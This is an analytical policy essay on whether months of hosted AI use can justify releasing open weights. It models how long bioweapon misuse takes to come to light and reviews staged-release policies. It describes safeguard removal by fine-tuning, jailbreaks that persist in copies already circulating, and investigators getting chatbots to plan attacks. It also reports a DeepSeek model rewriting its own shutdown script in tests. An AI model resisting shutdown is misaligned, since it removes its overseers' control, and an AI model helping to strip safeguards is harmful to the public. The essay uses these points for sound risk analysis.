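Biopreparat was a Soviet biological weapons programme hidden behind civilian research. In 1979 an accident at a Soviet military plant released anthrax. The Heritage Foundation's *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat* puts the death toll at 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected otherwise but did not learn the programme's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

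Among these cases, only the anthrax letters were recognized as a biological weapon within six months of the starting date. For a hosted model the delay would often be longer, because it starts when someone uses the model to prepare rather than when they attack. Aum Shinrikyo began trying to make biological weapons in 1990, five years before police found out.

Carus notes that almost all bioterrorists try to keep their use of an agent secret, often because the plan works only if the outbreak looks natural. Failed and covert attempts are therefore likely to surface late, while a successful mass attack would probably be obvious within weeks. A developer that hopes to learn from failed attempts before one succeeds may not hear of them in time.

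### Chatbot use that came to light after violence

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. The attacker had used ChatGPT, and the dates show how information about that use emerged:

- **June 2025.** OpenAI's automated system flagged the attacker's account, staff reviewed it and the company closed it. O’Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president writing to a Canadian minister, explained that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", so they did not tell the police.
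- **After 10 February 2026.** When the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.
- **21 February.** News of the earlier ban was out, as in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).
- **Late September.** The magazine Mother Jones published what it said were the attacker's conversations, without disclosing its sources, according to paNOW's *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026).
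- **24 November.** Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, described a further media report that ChatGPT had given practical advice about weapon accessories.

The attack came about eight months after the ban, and another seven months passed before the public could read what the attacker had allegedly asked. A six-month observation window that opened in June 2025 would have ended in December with no attack and one closed account among many. OpenAI had the precursor in its logs from the start, but nobody understood its significance until after people had died.

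*OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that Sam Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under its revised rules. A lawsuit by British Columbia alleges that in June 2025 OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police and the company's leaders overruled it. If the allegation is true, the delay came from a decision rather than poor detection, and a developer could shorten it.

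In other cases the link to a chatbot emerged sooner. A man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, and six days later police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning. A man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs on 17 May 2025, and in early June federal prosecutors disclosed that he had consulted an AI chat program about explosives. Some plots surface before anyone is hurt. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"*, a review by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, opens with a teenager whom Montreal police arrested in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police alleged that the teenager had used AI.

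These delays are short because bombings and shootings are obvious, and investigators could then search the attackers' devices and accounts. Police would have no reason to investigate someone who secretly tried to grow a pathogen and failed.

### How delay shrinks a window

An attempt that begins in the last week of an observation window has almost no time to surface before the developer decides. To calculate how much this reduces exposure, suppose attempts occur at a steady rate and the delay before they surface follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m years. A hidden attempt then has the same chance of surfacing in any given week, however long it has been hidden.

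In a window of length T, an attempt at time t has T − t left in which to surface. It does so with probability 1 − exp(−(T − t)/m). Adding up this probability over every possible t from 0 to T gives:

effective exposure = T − m × (1 − exp(−T/m))

With a mean delay of two years, a six-month window has an effective exposure of 0.5 − 2 × (1 − exp(−0.25)), or about 0.06 years, which is roughly three weeks. The chance of noticing a problem that causes one attempt a year falls from 39 percent with no delay to less than 6 percent.

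The table gives the upper bound on attempts per year after a window in which none surfaced, assuming every attempt eventually surfaces. A detection probability below 100 percent would raise all the figures.

| Average delay | 6-month window | 1-year window | 3-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 month | 7.2 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 1 year | 28 | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 52 | 14 | 2.1 |
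| 5 years | 124 | 32 | 4.0 |

When the window is much shorter than the average delay, doubling it nearly quadruples the effective exposure, which is close to T²/(2m) for a window of length T and an average delay of m. With an average delay of two years, extending the window from six months to a year cuts the bound from 52 to 14. The extra months add exposure and also give earlier attempts more time to surface.

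### Why the correction needs known delays

Epidemiologists routinely correct for late reports. Suppose a health department has received 40 reports of people who fell ill on Monday, and from experience it expects half of such reports to have arrived by now. It divides 40 by 0.5 and estimates 80 cases. With no reports, this division gives zero whatever the delay, so a developer with no reported misuse has to correct its exposure instead, meaning the time its model has been in service. Both corrections require knowing what fraction of cases surface within each length of time.

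A health department can learn this from thousands of past cases with two known dates. For weapons attempts there are a handful, and knowing the average would not be enough anyway. All four patterns in the next table have an average delay of two years:

| Pattern of delays | Effective exposure in 6 months | Upper bound per year |
|---|---|---|
| Half surface after one month on average, half after almost four years | 82 days | 13 |
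| Exponential | 21 days | 52 |
| A year of preparation on average, then a year of concealment | 6 days | 180 |
| Exactly two years every time | None | No limit |

The exponential pattern used above is fairly generous because it lets some projects surface almost immediately. The third row is closer to a real project that needs months of work before anyone could notice it.

Estimates based on recent cases can make the delays look too short, because cases with longer delays have not yet surfaced. In the 1980s, early AIDS cases suggested that people developed the disease within a few years of HIV infection. Later studies put the typical time at around ten years.

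The same would happen with AI misuse. Suppose capable models have been available for two years, people have misused them at a steady rate, and the true average delay is two years. The attempts that have surfaced would show an average delay of only about seven months. Someone who took the Las Vegas and Palm Springs cases as typical would underestimate the delay in the same way, and would also be confusing bombings with covert projects. Statisticians can correct for this bias if they know the shape of the delay distribution, but two years of data contain almost no information about delays of five or ten years.

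### Whether AI makes attempts faster

If AI shortened preparation, attempts would surface sooner, and a given period of hosted service would reveal more. Some evidence suggests that AI speeds up individual steps, such as growing cells in the Active Site trial and drafting a grant application in one of Anthropic's 2026 cases. But the trial showed no clear gain on the core tasks as a whole, and writing an application is a small part of a laboratory project.

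Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. The result shows that safeguards can fail, but it doesn't measure how much time the help would save someone who could also use a search engine.

Aum Shinrikyo's history gives a reason to doubt that better plans alone would save years. The group had trained scientists and, in Carus's judgement, resources comparable to those of some governments, yet its several years of work on biological weapons are not known to have harmed anyone. A model that could troubleshoot failed experiments might have helped it more than one that could only write plans. Nobody has run an experiment long enough to measure how much time such help would save over a whole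 project.

Even if AI greatly shortened preparation, the delay between an attempt and its discovery would remain. In the pattern with a year of preparation and a year of concealment, cutting preparation to three months would raise the effective exposure of a six-month window from six days to 17 and lower the upper bound from about 180 attempts a year to 63. Almost all of the Rajneeshees' year of secrecy came after the poisonings, so faster preparation would barely have shortened it.

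Faster preparation would also add to the danger. A group that needs three months instead of a year can try more often, and the police and the provider have less time to notice each attempt before it becomes an attack.

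## From a quiet window to a decision on releasing the weights

After six months without a detected incident, a developer has to allow for the possibility that incidents are too rare to have happened yet, that some were missed, and that others may be discovered late, and the effects of these multiply. It then has to judge whether people will use the downloaded weights much as they used the hosted service.

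### Six months in one calculation

Suppose that people using a hosted model carry out an average of one biological attack a year. An attack here means any use of a biological weapon, even a covert or failed one, so most would hurt few people or nobody. One attack a year is 20 times the rate of confirmed terrorist use in Carus's list for the twentieth century, so the model in this example has made the world much more dangerous. Suppose also that the detection probability is 0.2 and that the surfacing delay averages two years and follows the exponential pattern from the previous section.

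1. The window lasts 0.5 years.
2. Most attacks would surface only after the window ends, which cuts the effective exposure to 0.058 years, or three weeks.
3. Four out of five attacks never come to light as AI misuse, which cuts it further to 0.0115 years, or about four days.
4. At one attack a year, the expected number of detected attacks is 0.0115, so the chance of detecting at least one is about 1.1 percent.

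Six months without a detected attack therefore provide only as much evidence about the attack rate as four days would if every attack were detected immediately. The upper bound is 260 attacks a year, compared with 6 if detection were perfect and immediate. Someone who began with even odds between one attack a year and one a century would still assign a probability of 49.7 percent to one a year. It would take about 17 years to have a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one attack.

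An attack that killed hundreds of people would be much harder to miss, but the attacker would still need time to prepare it. If every attack came to light an average of one year after the attacker first used the model, six months of hosting would have a 10 percent chance of revealing one.

The table changes the inputs of the original example:

| Change to the example | Chance of detecting an attack in six months | Window needed for a 95% chance |
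|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 17 years |
| Ten attacks a year | 11% | 3.1 years |
| One attack a decade | 0.1% | 152 years |
| Every attack detected, same delay | 5.6% | 4.8 years |
| No delay, same detection probability | 9.5% | 15 years |
| Every attack detected at once | 39% | 3 years |

In a short window, the delay lowers the chance of seeing misuse more than poor detection does. Removing the delay raises the six-month chance from 1.1 to 9.5 percent, while perfect detection raises it only to 5.6 percent. In a long window, poor detection matters more, because a two-year delay adds about two years to the time needed regardless of the window's length, while a detection probability of 0.2 makes the rest of that time five times as long.

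Doubling the attack rate or the detection probability roughly doubles the chance of detecting an attack within six months, and halving the average delay nearly doubles it. Doubling the window to a year nearly quadruples the chance, but only to 4.2 percent. A developer can improve its monitoring and host the model for longer, but it has little influence over how soon the police discover a covert project. None of these changes makes a quiet window informative about attacks, so the choice of which event to watch for matters more.

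### The same six months with precursors

Now suppose the developer counts precursors, such as sustained suspicious research efforts, and that there are 50 of them for every attack. Its monitors immediately recognise 20 percent of them. At one attack a year, there would be 25 precursors in six months, and the monitors would detect an average of five. The chance of detecting at least one would be 99.3 percent, and a window of less than four months would be enough for a 95 percent chance.

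This result depends on how well the monitoring works. In the earlier example of a provider whose analysts could read only 1,000 of a million flags, the whole system recognised 0.09 percent of dangerous accounts. At that rate, the chance of detecting a precursor in six months falls to about 2 percent.

The upper bound on attacks depends even more on the assumption of 50 precursors per attack, a ratio nobody has measured. If the developer detects no precursors in six months, the upper bound is 30 precursors a year. That means at most 0.6 attacks a year if there are 50 precursors per attack, 6 if there are five, and 0.06 if there are 500.

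Detecting some precursors does not remove this difficulty. Five detected in six months would imply about 50 a year, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 16 to 117. If there are 50 precursors for every attack, that means 0.3 to 2.3 attacks a year, a range of about seven to one. Not knowing whether the ratio is five or 500 widens the range by another factor of 100.

The ratio of precursors to attacks probably also varies between attackers, since experts need less help than novices. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that the attackers would all be novices, with 50 precursors per attack, or all be experts, with two. After six months without a detected precursor, the probability it assigns to the higher attack rate falls from 50 to about 30 percent. If it were sure the ratio was 50, that probability would fall below 1 percent. Nearly all the remaining danger at the higher rate would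 come from experts, who are also more likely to succeed.

This can change the decision. Under Kaur's rule from the section on arithmetic, a developer that considers a bad release 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay can release the weights only if the probability of danger is no higher than about 1 percent. The table shows what happens to a developer that starts at 10 percent:

| Evidence from six months | Probability of the higher attack rate | Release under the rule? |
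|---|---|---|
| No detected attacks | 9.9% | No |
| No detected precursors, ratio known to be 50 | 0.08% | Yes |
| No detected precursors, ratio equally likely to be 50 or two | 4.5% | No |

The developer has the same logs in the second and third rows. It would release the weights in one case and withhold them in the other because of an assumption about how attackers behave.

### Whether hosted use predicts open-weight use

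All these figures are for the hosted service. The attack rate could be several times higher after the weights are released, and most of the differences between hosted and open-weight use make the hosted record understate the risk of release.

#### Safeguards come off

Users can train away an open-weight model's refusals with little effort. Casper and colleagues report that when outside testers attack models designed to resist such training, even the best defences have held for only several hundred training steps. The developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands of steps, but even that many might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

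Not every attacker needs the skill to strip the safeguards from released weights. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can do it once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. On a hosted service, each user has to get past the safeguards separately, and the host can block the method when it notices it.

A provider's safeguards can change how a model behaves. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 percent of tests with the provider's filters active and 40 percent without them. Rewriting a shutdown script is a failure of control rather than misuse, but a developer could make the same comparison for biological requests to estimate, at least roughly, how far the hosted record understates what people can get from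 the weights.

The difference is smaller for models that hardly refuse anything. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the evaluators could not finish the hacking test. Months of hosting GLM-5.2 without extra filters would therefore resemble open-weight use more closely than months of hosting Claude, but would also be more dangerous.

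#### Monitoring keeps people away

Suppose nine in ten would-be attackers avoid the hosted service and wait for the weights. If release would lead to one attack a year, hosting would produce only one a decade, along with five precursors a year instead of 50. The chance of detecting at least one precursor in six months would fall from 99 to 39 percent.

#### Methods improve, and copies remain

People keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. Casper and colleagues note that a little further training, or letting a model reason for longer, can raise its abilities well above those its developer advertised. They also describe a model that could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper, even though its developers had removed the subject from its training data. A model that seemed harmless during the hosted window could become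 more useful to an attacker once someone built the right tools around it.

In *Security Stress Test*, the research organisation FAR.AI warns that a method for getting past an open-weight model's safeguards, once shared, keeps working indefinitely because nobody can patch the copies in circulation.

Copies of released weights can stay in use for years, which matters even if the attack rate is low. At an average of one attack a decade, the chance of at least one attack is about 5 percent in six months but 63 percent in ten years. A limit on the attack rate that seems acceptable for a six-month trial may therefore be far too high for a permanent release.

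#### Reasons the hosted record may overstate the risk

Open weights are also harder to use than a chatbot. Tse and colleagues argue that running and modifying the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the main danger comes from well-resourced attackers. A novice who could get help from an app within minutes might never manage to run the same model at home. This protection weakens when computing becomes cheaper or another company hosts a version with its safeguards removed.

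Attackers will eventually move to newer models, so the extra harm from one release should eventually fall. Defenders can use the weights too, but this helps more in some fields than others. A software company can fix a flaw that a model finds, but a hospital cannot protect its patients from a new pathogen in the same way.

None of these offsetting effects is large enough to rely on against well-funded groups, which can afford the hardware and are the least likely to reveal themselves on a hosted service.

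### Tests that narrow the gap

Thinking Machines proposes hosted fine-tuning as an intermediate stage, which would let a provider see what sort of training people attempt and whether it brings out dangerous abilities. The company notes that hosted fine-tuning lets people do more harm than an ordinary API does, though less than open weights.

Casper and colleagues suggest that malicious users will have little reason to disguise their training data if the provider does not restrict it. That is true for users who only want to get past an automatic filter, but those who fear the police still have good reason to hide the purpose of the training or stay away. Hosted fine-tuning therefore reduces the gap caused by safeguards more than the gap caused by monitoring.

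In adversarial fine-tuning, a developer trains its own model to comply with harmful requests, as an attacker might, and then tests what it can do. OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The leading open-weight models of the time scored about the same, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

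Thinking Machines ran a similar experiment on Inkling and Inkling-Small, its first open-weight models. The versions trained to comply gave no more uplift on biological, chemical or hacking tasks than existing open-weight models. The company also had four outside organisations test Inkling, and its own staff measured performance across a wide range of harms. It published the weights because it concluded that they would add little to the risk from models that anyone could already download. It did not cite a record of quiet hosted use among its reasons.

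Developers can run these tests on a model without its refusals, and they don't have to wait for an attacker to appear. But the tests cover only the methods that testers try. Casper and colleagues point out that most research concerns fine-tuning, though people can also weaken safeguards by merging models, removing parts of them or training another model on their output. Testing everything would cost too much, and nobody yet knows which combinations a developer can safely skip.

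David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Zhang also reports that Anthropic admitted that month it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. If extensive tests cannot establish that a model is safe, a quiet period on a service with strong safeguards will not do so either.

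Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker they have in mind before testing, including the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. The same description would be useful for an observation window. Six months of hosting may provide some evidence about an impatient novice who needs a lot of help, but almost none about a funded team with a five-year plan. Without specifying an attacker, a developer could test its model against novices, watch a service that experts avoid, and report both results as evidence about misuse in general.

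### What developers and reviewers propose

Several organisations now recommend giving people access to powerful models in stages. None of the proposals discussed here specifies how many quiet months, or how much use, would justify releasing the weights.

#### Thinking Machines and Z.AI

Under the approach Thinking Machines published in July 2026, a model could start with a limited group of API users, then become available to the public under monitoring, and eventually be released with open weights. The company says the sequence need not end in releasing the weights. It leaves open what evidence each step requires, how to treat uncertainty, and which findings should halt progress. It plans to publish stop conditions later.

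The conditions for moving from one stage to the next will matter more than the list of stages. Without them, a developer can move forward after any result short of a disaster. A useful condition would state, before hosting begins, how many confirmed precursors would delay a release and how likely the monitoring must be to detect planted test cases.

The framework by Tse and colleagues, a joint project of Concordia AI and Z.AI, sorts models into three zones. Developers can release the weights of green models immediately. Red models stay unpublished until the developer has evaluated them again. Options for yellow models, which fall in between, include vetted access and API hosting while the developer evaluates whether to release the weights.

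Z.AI followed such a sequence with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it released the weights after completing its safety evaluations. The case shows that a company competing on open models can release a model in stages. The framework does not give the length of each stage or the amount of use, so other developers cannot tell how much evidence Z.AI considered enough.

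The framework also argues that a model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability if its weights will be open. The developer should judge the model by what a well-resourced attacker could get it to do after modifying it, rather than by how the released version behaves. This sensibly accounts for the difference between hosted and open-weight use, but the framework relies on overall judgement and does not specify how much lower the threshold should be.

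#### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek, one of the best-known developers of open-weight models, published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The company will approve hosting and the release of weights separately, so permission to host a model does not carry over. In each of four areas (hacking, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control), it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones. ChinaTechNews describes three tiers:

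| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of unacceptable risks ("red lines"), measures to reduce risk, consideration of a phased rollout, and approval by an ethics committee |
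| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Approval by the committee, and only if the analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red lines |

Before releasing any weights, DeepSeek will also test the model without the filters that protect its hosted service. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of evidence from hosted use. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove dangerous capabilities, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

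DeepSeek must consider a phased rollout for L2 models but is not required to carry one out. ChinaTechNews mentions no minimum period of hosting. It reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts joining when needed. A committee like this can stop a bad release, but outsiders will have trouble judging whether it had good grounds for approving a release.

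The comparison with other open models also changes over time. Suppose DeepSeek hosts an L2 model for six months and a rival publishes a stronger open-weight model in the fifth. DeepSeek's model would then fall into L1, and the extra conditions would no longer apply, because attackers could already download the stronger model. But Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. If each of ten releases raised the total risk by 10 percent, the total would end up about 2.6 times as high.

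#### What other reviewers found

Common practice lags behind written policies. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND study by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), proposes four approaches to evaluating the particular risks of open weights and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. For most developers, then, basic tests designed for open weights would be a bigger improvement than a few months of hosting.

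*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only as far as its demonstrated safety allows. For some models, this could mean letting only approved researchers download the weights, as medical databases do with sensitive records. Others could stay in a "sandbox", where researchers can experiment on them without receiving the weights.

Casper and colleagues discuss technical ways for a developer to keep some control. It could give users part of a model and keep the rest on its servers, lock the model to particular hardware, or encrypt it so that every request still has to pass through the developer. If these worked, the developer could continue observing for years while users got some of the benefits of open weights. But attackers can currently reconstruct small hidden parts of a model easily, and the encryption methods so far handle models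 with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones.

### The case for and against relying on a window

An observation window can reveal common misuse, as its supporters argue. Suppose criminals use a model for 100 fraud schemes a year, and the provider recognises a fifth of them after an average delay of one month. The provider would have a more than 99.9 percent chance of detecting at least one scheme within six months. The developer could learn which tricks people use and whether its tests had missed them, and it might find a problem serious enough to cancel the release.

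The hosted period also gives other people time to prepare. Thinking Machines recommends offering early access to organisations that defend computer systems, so they can repair weaknesses before the public gets the model. Researchers with full access to the weights could study how easy the safeguards are to remove. The period has these benefits even if no attacker appears during it. They are greatest in computer security, where six months is long enough to fix a lot of software, and smaller in biology, where better vaccines or screening of DNA orders may take years.

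A window can stop a bad release only if the developer is willing to cancel the release. It will have told customers to expect the weights and may lose users to a rival while it waits. Under that pressure, a team could easily start treating the end of the six months as the release date and each ambiguous account as something to explain away.

The main objection is that people will treat silence as proof of safety. Özcan and colleagues write that the lack of catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety." Taken literally, this is slightly overstated, because silence is always some evidence of safety when misuse can be detected. But in the worked example, silence changed the probability of the higher attack rate by only 0.3 percentage points, which should not affect a decision. A press release announcing "six months of safe use by millions of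 people" would suggest much stronger evidence of safety.

A quiet record could also become an excuse to test less. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* discusses a DeepSeek model that was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. There were few known cases of serious harm from the company's models, but the article argues that this was no reason to skip safety tests, because a later model could cross a dangerous threshold without warning. The article's example is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator released before people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Direct tests might have revealed this ability before anyone downloaded the model.

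#### Who has to prove what

Others object to the delay itself. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that powerful open models should be legal by default, and that governments should restrict them only on confident evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. The concern is that without open models, everyone will depend on a few companies for essential technology. The essay cites the modified versions that developers have shared, including 140,000 based on Meta's Llama models and 160,000 based on Alibaba's Qwen. It allows for outside evaluations before release and a written explanation of the decision.

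The worked example somewhat supports this view. If a government required a hosted period long enough to have a 95 percent chance of revealing attacks that occur at a rate of one a year, developers would wait 17 years. Such a rule would in effect ban open weights, and it would produce no useful evidence during the wait.

The essay's August 2025 claim that even the best models gave malicious people only negligible advantages has held up less well. In 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues measured a fourfold gain in novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks. Success on a computer is still far from a working weapon, but it is no longer safe to assume that the advantage from the strongest models is negligible.

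The disagreement is about the burden of proof. AI Frontiers would restrict a model only after confident evidence of danger, so six months without observed catastrophic misuse would lead to release. Özcan and colleagues would require credible evidence that a model's risks are manageable before opening it, so the same six months would lead to more restrictions.

Whether a developer should have to prove a model is safe before releasing its weights depends on what the model adds. Demanding proof gains little when the model is clearly weaker than existing open models in every dangerous area. If the model would give everybody a new biological capability, the developer should have to prove it is safe, because the losses from waiting are limited and nobody can reverse the release.

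### When a comparable open model is months away

A developer also cannot protect the public for long by withholding a capability that others are about to publish. Zhang cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. In a 2026 evaluation described by The Next Web, the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology.

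Competitors may not be equally cautious. In 2025 Anthropic treated its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical and biological weapons. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek's open-weight R1, after an update in May of that year, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less useful to a weapons programme. But there was no agreed test that both companies had to pass.

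This limits how long a window is worth keeping open, but it also means a short window can be useful even if it detects no attacks. Suppose that releasing a model would cause one extra attack a year, and that a rival will publish an equally dangerous model in six months. Hosting the model until then prevents half an attack on average, although it has only about a 1 percent chance of detecting one. Hosting it for another year prevents no further attacks if the attackers use the rival's model.

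The argument is easy to abuse, because any developer can claim that somebody else will publish soon. It is convincing when a comparable model is already available and tests confirm that it matches the developer's own model in the specific area of concern. It is much weaker for the leading developer, whose release may make the capability public for the first time and whose weights can help others catch up.

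A rival's release also makes the rest of the hosted record less informative. In the precursor example, suppose that a comparable open model appears after two months and everyone planning an attack switches to it. The hosted service then has an 81 percent chance of detecting a precursor in those two months and no chance in the remaining four. Its logs would contain fewer signs of attack planning because the attackers had moved to computers that no provider can monitor.
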